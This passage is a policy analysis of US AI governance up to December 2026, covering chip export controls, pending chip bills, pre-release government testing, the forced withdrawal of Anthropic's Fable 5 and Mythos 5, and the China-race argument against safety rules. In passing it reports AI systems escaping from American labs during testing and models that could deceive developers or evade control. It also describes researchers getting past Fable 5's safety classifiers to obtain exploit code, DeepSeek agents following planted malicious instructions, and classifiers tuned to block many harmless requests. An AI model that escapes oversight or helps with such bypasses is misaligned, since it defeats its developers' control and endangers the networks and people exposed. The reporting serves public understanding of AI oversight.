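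The controls also risk deepening mistrust. China's foreign ministry responded to the 2022 rule by accusing Washington of trying to "wantonly hobble Chinese enterprises". The Cairo Review argues that global safety rules can't work without China, and that Beijing will not join them while Washington is trying to hold back China's AI industry. It adds that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made, sooner than they otherwise would. Nobody can reliably quantify that risk. But the two governments distrusted each other before the controls, and a friendlier chip policy wouldn't have guaranteed a safety agreement.

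As safety policy, the controls constrain only Chinese developers, although the government applied export-control law to American models in 2026. The October rule did not require any American developer to test its models, report incidents or protect its weights. The controls count as a safety measure if Chinese developers are more dangerous than the American ones who get the chips, as many hawks believe, or if somebody makes the Americans use their lead for safety, which nobody in government had done by December 2026.

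### How the Trump administration loosened the controls

The Biden administration tightened the controls several times, and in January 2025 it added a worldwide system of chip limits called the AI Diffusion Framework. In April, the Trump administration went further in one respect by blocking sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the earlier limits. The H20 was especially useful for running finished models rather than training them. In May, the administration withdrew the Diffusion Framework.

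President Trump dropped the ban on the H20 in the summer, after Huang lobbied him in person, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American chips than if it had none. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called this "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

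Like Lutnick, Khan and Flynn had wanted China to depend on American and allied chips. They wanted this dependence in order to stop dangerous uses, whereas Lutnick wanted customers, but the positions were close enough that policy could move from one to the other with a change of president. Lutnick's choice of words offended Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20. Within weeks, according to Phenomenal World, China's internet regulator had banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

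Trump then went beyond the H20, saying he would allow "approved customers" in China to buy the H200, a much stronger chip, if the government received 25 per cent of the profits. MeriTalk reported that Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing in January 2026 that this was not a routine commercial decision. The controls could also be used in bargaining with Beijing, and Senate Democrats were pressing Trump about them when he met Xi Jinping that September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

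The policy survived the change of president in a weaker form. Chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line, one generation beyond the H200, still could not be sold to China. Whether less powerful chips could be sold depended on the president's wishes, which could change from month to month. Because the executive branch had created the controls without Congress, it could also relax them on its own.

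### The chip bills of 2025 and 2026

Several members of Congress tried to take that decision out of the president's hands.

| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first refusal on advanced chips before companies sell them to countries under an arms embargo | Not law; Congress dropped it from the 2025 defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced AI chips sent abroad | Leaders have agreed to put it in the 2026 defence bill |
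| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Leaders have agreed to put it in the 2026 defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines; give allies 150 days to align their rules | Leaders have agreed to put it in the 2026 defence bill |

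Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act in the Senate. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and Congress took it out of the annual defence bill in 2025. The act is an odd measure for somebody worried about losing control of AI, because its first effect would be to send more chips to American developers, who could use them to develop AI faster.

Supporters of chip export controls openly gave coherent reasons for them that don't require anyone to believe AI itself might be dangerous. In June 2026, Sen. Jim Banks and Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House, discussed both bills at a think tank. *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026), from Banks's office, records the conversation. Mast called America "the superhero in this fight" and China "the supervillain", and Banks said that in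 a war you don't give the enemy your best weapons. The same month, David Feith, another former Trump official, defended export controls to the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream* (2026) as a way to preserve the country's technological, economic and security advantages.

The Chip Security Act comes closest to letting the government know where computing power is, which safety advocates had wanted. It would allow for inspections, statements from companies, or signals that give a chip's location. The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But the bill covers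 only chips that leave the country, so it would give officials no information about what American developers do with the far larger number that stay.

The MATCH Act returns to CSET's original plan to restrict chipmaking machines jointly with the Netherlands and Japan. A Republican and a Democratic senator were among the sponsors who introduced it in April (FDD, *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race*, 2026). By July, members of Congress were trying to attach three of the chip bills to the next defence bill, and Beijing was denouncing them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

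Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing at which Huang conceded that smuggling was happening. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that negotiators had already softened the MATCH Act to let companies such as the Dutch firm ASML keep servicing restricted machines in China with American permission. Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 there and told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it had made $2.4 billion from weaker chips the quarter before.

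The three measures were part of the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, so they had a better chance of becoming law than any of the AI safety bills of 2026. If they had passed on their own, the president could have vetoed them with few political consequences. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give the limit on the best chips a firmer basis than the October 2022 rule had, but its ban is guaranteed for only 18 months.

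## Government testing and control of American models

Chip controls do not restrict American developers, and by December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier models. But Biden required developers to report on their models, officials under both Biden and Trump tested the models, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models off the market.

Security language made government testing and control of American models possible because it can give officials legal authority as well as persuade people. A president who wants to regulate an industry without a new law has to find an existing one that allows it, and the laws that give presidents the most freedom deal with war, spying and trade with hostile countries. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, with China in mind. Officials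 who use such a law have to give a security reason even if nobody needs persuading.

This helps the defence of the China argument less than it might seem. Government lawyers didn't need AI safety advocates to tell them about these laws, and a threat from terrorists or hackers can justify using them as well as a race with Beijing can. Relying on these laws also limits what the government can do, because Congress didn't write them to make AI models safe. The Defense Production Act let officials ask developers questions, and export-control law let them keep foreigners away from a product.

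### The reporting rule of October 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but one part required companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold the Romney bill later used. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

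Developers had to describe how they trained their models and protected the weights, and to report the results of their safety tests. The order named tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself or spread. Its definition of the models of concern included those that could evade human control through deception. A federal rule thus covered loss of control a year before the Romney bill, which barely touched on it.

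The order's authority came from a part of the Defense Production Act that lets the government survey industry about its ability to support national defence. That part only allows the government to collect information, so officials could not have used the order to stop a model's release, even if the test results were alarming. Republicans and business groups objected that Congress had meant the Act for military supplies and emergencies, not for supervising software companies.

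Safety advocates can claim some credit for this rule. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, by then led by Jason Matheny, had played a key part in drafting the order. Matheny's standing with security officials probably helped. But the rule applied to developers in America and would have made just as much sense if China had no AI industry.

The White House said in January 2024 that companies had begun to report. That September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent regulation requiring quarterly reports but never completed it. The rule's legal basis in national defence did not stop Trump from revoking the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In a later order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one.

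### Voluntary tests and a change of name

Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, known as NSM-25, gave orders to agencies but let companies refuse to have their models tested. It made the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, the main contact for developers who volunteered. The institute had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, malicious acts that a model carries out on its own, and the ability to build other models that could do these things.

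The memorandum also assigned testing to agencies that handle secrets. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government networks, was to test models' hacking abilities, and the Energy Department, which looks after the nuclear arsenal, was to test nuclear risks. Involving them makes sense because testers can't tell whether a model gives correct advice about building a nuclear weapon unless they know the correct advice, which the government keeps secret.

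The AI Safety Institute dated from November 2023 and was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards and doesn't regulate companies. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out other frontier developers and didn't require anyone to publish the results. The institute did publish some results. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

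In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but the mission he gave the centre was largely about national security. It would test for "demonstrable" risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, look for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' models, and help protect American companies from burdensome rules abroad.

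Defenders of national-security framing can reasonably argue that it saved the office. The new administration scrapped Biden's order but kept the testers, their agreements with companies, and the work it could describe as security. The framing also meant dropping the word "safety" and much of the interest in loss of control. But the companies had also wanted the office to survive. In October 2024, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others signed a letter asking Congress to make it permanent, and an administration friendly to industry might have listened to them however the office described its work.

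CAISI's best-known work in 2025 was on Chinese models. That autumn it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. AI agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. These findings are useful for understanding misuse, and CAISI had to run the same tests on American models to make the comparison. But the government has no authority over DeepSeek, and Lutnick used the results to warn customers against foreign AI. Scores like these also can't show whether an American model would resist its own developers.

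Other developers joined the voluntary tests in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The following month, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on what leading models can do. If so, legislators and outside scientists learned less about the models, although officials continued to learn about them.

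NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said the old memorandum had slowed the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers. Under NSPM-11, military and intelligence agencies must adopt the best models quickly, from several companies, and make sure the systems are "robust, steerable, controllable". An advocate worried about loss of control might have chosen the same words, but they cover only the systems the agencies themselves use. NSPM-11 also requires prior approval before anyone disables or modifies an AI system that American forces depend on. This protects soldiers from a supplier that withdraws its model in a dispute. Read literally, it would also require a developer that had found a dangerous fault to get permission before switching the model off.

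### The order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that only selected organisations could have it. This alarmed an administration that had spent a year telling other governments not to regulate AI. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order. The White House published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

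Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can choose those partners together. A draft that Trump declined to sign in May would have allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). The order also set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

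All of this was voluntary, and a clause ruled out using that part of the order to create a mandatory licence. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models, saying that doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

Opinions of the order differed. CSIS, in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, saw little appetite for regulating the industry. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought Trump had created the basis for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned developers that they would have little chance of contesting a designation, since the record would be classified and the order set no published standard for designations.

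The benchmark's limits matter more for safety than any of this. Nothing in the text would bring a model that is poor at hacking under review, even if it could guide someone well in making pathogens or tended to deceive its developers. The Congressional Research Service described a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks and other threats. The 30 days also come before a release, and a model can escape during a company's own tests, as happened at OpenAI that July, before any such review begins.

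### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week after the order, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who used it to defend networks. Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests so that they would miss fewer harmful ones.

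Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a way round the classifiers. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 on the Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from both models, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic couldn't reliably check each customer's nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody.

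Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details and officials had offered only verbal evidence. Before the release, Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities, and Anthropic thought narrow failures like the one Amazon found were unavoidable for any developer. It wrote that recalling models over such failures would stop every company from releasing new ones. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a clear and fair process set by statute.

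Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same exploit. If that is right, a foreign spy who lost access to Fable 5 that Friday could have done the same thing with a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models so others could check it, and the government has not published its own evidence. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration complained that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

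On 26 June Lutnick let an approved list of organisations use Mythos 5 again, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned on 1 July.

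In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models, according to a letter described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also promised earlier government access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the evaluators, and computing power for government tests. These promises may be the most useful result of the affair, because they give officials information about an American developer's most capable models before the public gets them.

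### A chip control applied to software

The Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that a particular product needs an export licence. As Just Security explained, it had fairly regularly sent such letters to American companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Commerce used the same method with Anthropic. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the letter cited a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that allows Commerce to require licences for specific transactions. The administration said it feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse the models.

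The decision came three days after a model's release, faster than any legislature could have acted. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

But it is doubtful that the law covers access to Claude. A customer sends Claude text and gets text back, while the model stays on computers that Anthropic controls. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether this access amounts to exporting or releasing the model. It suggests that Commerce could in principle have put the models on its formal list of controlled items. Biden's AI Diffusion Framework had added the weights of the most advanced closed models to that list, but the Trump administration had withdrawn the framework a year earlier. Anthropic complied with the letter,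 and Lutnick lifted the controls before any court had to decide whether the law applied.

The letter also made for a strange safety measure because it relied on export rules, which restrict access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check its customers' nationality, an American criminal could have kept Fable 5 while a Canadian protecting a hospital's network lost it. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone only because it couldn't make that check.

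### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models, but at the government's request it offered them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, who had urged Congress to license AI developers in 2023, called this "bad news". The risk-analysis company RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI thought the limited release was the best route to a wider one but did not want this kind of government access process to become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

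The GPT-5.6 case helps to explain the Anthropic one. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February over the company's limits on military use of Claude, and the Pentagon had tried to designate it a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials were motivated more by a wish to hurt a company they disliked than by fear of the model. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the restriction of GPT-5.6 to show that Anthropic had not been singled out. The restriction does suggest that the government was worried about advanced models more widely. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic got an order three days after its own, so hostility may still have affected how officials treated the two companies.

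### Licensing without a statute

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the argument at greater length. It was published by the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where Conner is vice president for technology policy. No single step was a licence, but after the order to Anthropic no developer could treat a government "request" as optional. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 two weeks later. By then the government was deciding which models could be released, when, and who could have them first.

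People on the right came to the same view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted that the voluntary programme would become compulsory approval in practice, and held that this had happened by the end of June. The James Madison Institute worried that if a company earns nothing from a model until officials approve it, the officials can demand concessions unrelated to safety, including limits on what the model may say.

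Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects to the lack of rules. The White House could, for example, name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, and nobody outside would know. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The Romney bill of 2024, with its appeals and court enforcement, would have restrained officials more than the system that developed without a law.

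Licensing can still be safety policy. Some safety advocates had asked for it, and they wanted the government to have the power to stop a dangerous release. But they expected developers to show that their models passed known tests. In June the government acted on a report it didn't publish, under a standard it hadn't set out, and accepted a fix for one technique. Kristoffersen (2026) argues in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices, and this case is a fair example. The episode made one model somewhat harder to misuse but did not address the risk of a model acting against its developers.

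Saif Khan, whose papers helped lay the groundwork for the chip controls, was among the critics. In remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS, he called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based". Khan, who had done the same kind of work inside the government, said the administration had dismissed the risks for so long that it hadn't hired the experts it needed.

### Thirty withheld records

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but wouldn't reveal what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Large developers knew more than the public did, and small companies couldn't prepare for rules that only their biggest competitors had read. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the preview had largely left out open-source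 developers, and that groups on the left and right wanted the text published.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the records on 7 August and then sued. In September it reached an agreement with the government and narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework, the list of trusted partners and the legal authority for the programme. On 30 October the government declined to release anything, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Officials had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and claimed that they couldn't release a single passage, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which examined the index that came with the refusal. One record is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered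 Models", which officials withheld partly under the exemption for classified information.

Keeping the benchmark secret is defensible, since a list of hacking tests might help hackers or let developers train their models to pass. It is much harder to justify hiding the programme's legal basis or how a company can contest a decision. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the framework makes AI safer. It may include tests for loss of control that the June order never mentioned, or it may cover only scheduling.

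### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, as another head.

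Trump said the force would coordinate federal work so that America leads in AI, and would protect and improve American lives. It is to consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump hadn't said what powers it would have or who would oversee it. The consumer regulator and the long list of groups to consult suggest a remit wider than spying and hacking. But an intelligence chief is in charge, and the announcement came after a summer in which AI systems escaped from American laboratories.

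### How the measures score

As safety-relevant policy, the measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Effect on American developers | Danger covered | Part played by security framing | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 reporting rule | Compulsory reports; no power to stop a release | Misuse and loss of control | Supplied the legal authority | Revoked in January 2025 |
| 2024 memorandum | Voluntary tests, some classified | Misuse and some loss of control | Shaped the whole document | Replaced in June 2026 |
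| AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Voluntary tests before release | Mainly misuse since 2025 | Probably helped it survive | Still testing; reportedly publishing less |
| June 2026 order | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Hacking | Supplied the main reason | In force; framework secret |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Forced withdrawal, then promises of access and reporting | Hacking, through foreign users | Supplied the legal authority | Lifted; Commerce can reimpose them |
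| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Delay at the government's request | Not stated, probably hacking | Made a refusal look risky | Over since July |
| Super Intelligence Force | None known | Not stated | Put an intelligence chief in charge | No published powers |

The 2023 rule had the best content of these measures, but it lasted less than fifteen months. It required every developer above a published threshold to report on loss of control. The 2026 measures have more force but cover much less.

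Defenders of security framing care most that the 2026 measures exist at all. Trump came to office promising to free the industry, and within eighteen months his administration was controlling the release of individual models, which Biden's never did. It acted when the danger was one the NSA could measure. CAISI could check Anthropic's safeguards within days because testers and companies had worked together for nearly two years. If advocates preserved that testing capacity by calling it security, they deserve credit for it.

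How much credit the China argument deserves depends on what moved the administration, which was most likely Mythos. A model that could break into banks and power stations would have worried even an official who had never met a safety advocate. Fear of China played a part, since the administration named Chinese spies among the people it wanted to keep away from the models. But officials didn't need to believe in a race with China to see the problem, and in the months before the order, the race had been an argument for leaving companies alone.

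The 2026 system may also discourage candour. Anthropic had announced that Mythos was dangerous, and it became the first company to lose its models. Amazon's researchers reported a weakness, and within days Amazon's customers had lost access too. The next developer to find something alarming might prefer to fix it quietly. A published rule could reduce this problem by specifying in advance what a company must report and what will happen after it does, as the 2023 order partly did.

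The 2026 arrangements bind neither the current president nor the next one, a weakness they share with the October 2022 chip controls. Lutnick shut down the two most powerful models on the market with a private letter. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* records that he announced the end of the controls in a post on X.

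## The same argument used against safety rules

President Trump signed the executive order on AI on 2 June 2026, twelve days later than planned. The White House had invited the heads of the leading companies to a signing on 21 May, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already in flight. According to PBS's *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* (2026), Trump disliked parts of the text. He told reporters that America was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

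The draft and the final order both asked only for voluntary reviews, but the draft allowed them to start up to 90 days before a release instead of 30. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, considered the draft about as modest as a federal measure on frontier AI could be. They report that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, called the president that morning and warned that voluntary reviews could turn into licensing, slow American companies and give China the lead. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build advanced models, made similar calls. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the order.

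China may not have been the whole reason for the postponement. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites people who said several chief executives couldn't come to the ceremony. But China was the reason the president gave in public. Some safety advocates had spent years telling Washington that America must stay ahead of China in AI, and Sacks used the same belief to hold up a safety measure.

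### One belief, two conclusions

People who believe it would be dangerous for China to get ahead can still disagree about whether the government should test American models. Supporters of chip controls also have to argue that the controls slow China more than they slow America. Those who want developers to guard their weights or test their models have to argue that a theft or a disaster at home would lose America its lead. Opponents of testing argue that tests slow American developers while Chinese ones carry on. If falling behind is the danger, anything that slows an American company is also a danger, and a safety test usually slows it a little.

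The logic of the China argument lets it be used against safety rules, whatever anyone's motives. An advocate who got a meeting by warning that China must not win then has to argue about how long a rule would delay developers, and the companies know far more than any congressional office about how long their own work takes.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, and asks whether dropping safety rules would help to win it. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, says this would require three things to be true: a burst of speed produces a lead that rivals can't quickly close, the rules slow development enough that dropping them makes a real difference, and being first brings more security than hasty, lightly supervised technology takes away. Abiri thinks all three are false.

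The article's best evidence is that America's lead over China has shrunk. On a website where users compare chatbots' answers, the top American model's advantage over the top Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though America had about ten times as much AI computing power and more than ten times as much private investment. If the lead can shrink that fast despite these advantages, it makes little sense to plan on winning first and writing the rules afterwards. But users' preferences are a rough guide to which country is ahead in hacking or weapons design. The same figures could also frighten an official into deregulating, because a shrinking lead makes each month seem more valuable.

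Abiri's evidence that rules impose little burden is weaker. Britain's financial regulator let firms try out new products under supervision, which cut their authorisation time by 40 per cent. The American drug regulator's median review time for a new medicine fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress modernised the process. Those cases show that a government can speed up a slow review, but even a faster review delays a product.

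Abiri also disputes that Chinese developers are free of rules. Since 2023 China has required companies to undergo security assessments before releasing chatbots to the public, and to respect "core socialist values". These rules are a good answer to Sacks, who said in January 2025 that President Biden's order on AI had "hamstrung" American companies with no regard for whether China would do the same. But review before release also delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot, which waited about six months for approval.

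Abiri argues that being first doesn't make a country safer, because models leak or get stolen, so a country that rushes soon gives its rivals the same dangerous abilities. With AGI there may be no second chance, because nobody could recall a system that had escaped its developers' control. That won't persuade a hawk who fears a Chinese victory about as much as losing control of AGI.

### Who has used the argument, and for what

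"When the Chips are Down", a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces how technology companies have cited competition with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Transformer's history of the AI race draws on this paper. Politicians have also used the China argument for many purposes.

| Date | Who invoked China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
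| 2016 | Senator Ted Cruz | American leadership in AI generally |
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Billions of government dollars for OpenAI |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Room to develop facial recognition; no break-up of Facebook |
| 2024 | A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047 |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Protection from state laws; freedom to train on copyrighted work |
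| 2025 | The American Edge Project, a campaign group funded by Meta | No "patchwork" of state AI laws |
| July 2025 | The White House | Less regulation; faster building of data centres |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future, a political fund started by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz | The election of candidates who favour the AI industry |
| May 2026 | David Sacks and President Trump | No 90-day voluntary reviews |

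The earliest clear case of someone using China to argue against regulation is Zuckerberg's Senate testimony in 2018. He was called to testify because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data. According to Transformer, he warned that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Abiri cites his notes for the hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Nobody at that hearing was proposing rules against catastrophic AI, but the argument was already available when such rules were proposed later.

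SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The website stopsb1047.com told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged them to contact their representatives. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. It's hard to say how much the warning about China contributed to the veto, because the bill's opponents had many other objections.

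The following March, OpenAI (2025) advised the White House on its forthcoming AI Action Plan. The submission mentions China, the Chinese state or the Communist Party more than 30 times and cites them to support every proposal. On copyright, for instance, OpenAI warned that if Chinese developers could train on anything and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

OpenAI argued against state laws more carefully than the website did. It counted 781 AI bills before state legislatures and argued that they benefit China, because a state can enforce its laws more easily on an American company than on a Chinese one. It said companies that volunteered to work with the federal government should therefore be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models, and cited SB 1047 as an example of such a rule. Altman had once asked for licensing, but the company now wanted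 cooperation with the government to be "purely voluntary".

The same submission supported some safety work. OpenAI wanted federal standards for testing models for national-security risks, and suggested "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute as the companies' single point of contact. It also suggested that the government could check foreign models for back doors. Three months later Howard Lutnick renamed the institute and gave it much the same job. That may be a coincidence, since officials had their own reasons for the change.

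The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens by declaring that America "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. To keep the lead, the plan says, private companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape", as quoted by Roll Call, and it discourages states from regulating AI. But it also supports biosecurity, model evaluations, research into how models work internally, and assessments of national-security risks, according to *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI policy. The entry notes that the plan applies mainly to the government, not private companies.

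AE Studio had expected roughly this when it told Republicans that alignment need not slow anyone down. The administration wanted to win the race with China, so it was willing to support safety research and voluntary tests, which took developers little time. It wouldn't support rules that might delay a release, at least until Anthropic's Mythos frightened it.

The argument doesn't always succeed. The Senate voted down the ban on enforcing state AI laws three weeks before the plan came out. In the week of the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters wrote to the president asking for tests and government approval before release. Kahn reports that the day after the cancellation, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, published a poll of Republican voters. In it, 79 per cent wanted the government to test models for safety before release, and 87 per cent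 wanted it to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules and commissioned the poll, so there is reason for some caution about the exact numbers. The results still suggest that Republican voters can care about national security without concluding that companies should be left alone.

### Whether safety advocates made it worse

The dates mostly count against any claim that safety advocates gave the industry this argument. Cruz, Altman and Zuckerberg all made their remarks before CSET opened in January 2019. Facebook could see for itself that senators were worried about China, and companies with this much money at stake would have found the argument on their own. Stopsb1047.com could have carried the same warning even if no safety advocate had ever mentioned China.

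Altman is harder to classify. He was one of the first people to warn American officials about a Chinese AGI project, and he was also running OpenAI, which in 2017 was a non-profit that promised to build AI safely and for everybody's benefit. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety, gave it $30 million that year. But Altman was asking for money when he gave the warning, and there was no safety rule for him to oppose.

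The dates also can't show whether advocates made the argument more persuasive, which they may have done by making a lead in AI seem more valuable. A senator who thinks of AI as a better search engine will mind a three-month delay from a safety rule much less than one who believes that the first country to reach AGI may dominate the others for good. That idea, known as "decisive strategic advantage", became popular in policy circles under Biden, according to Transformer. CSET, RAND and Open Philanthropy were apparently among the organisations that shaped the administration's thinking.

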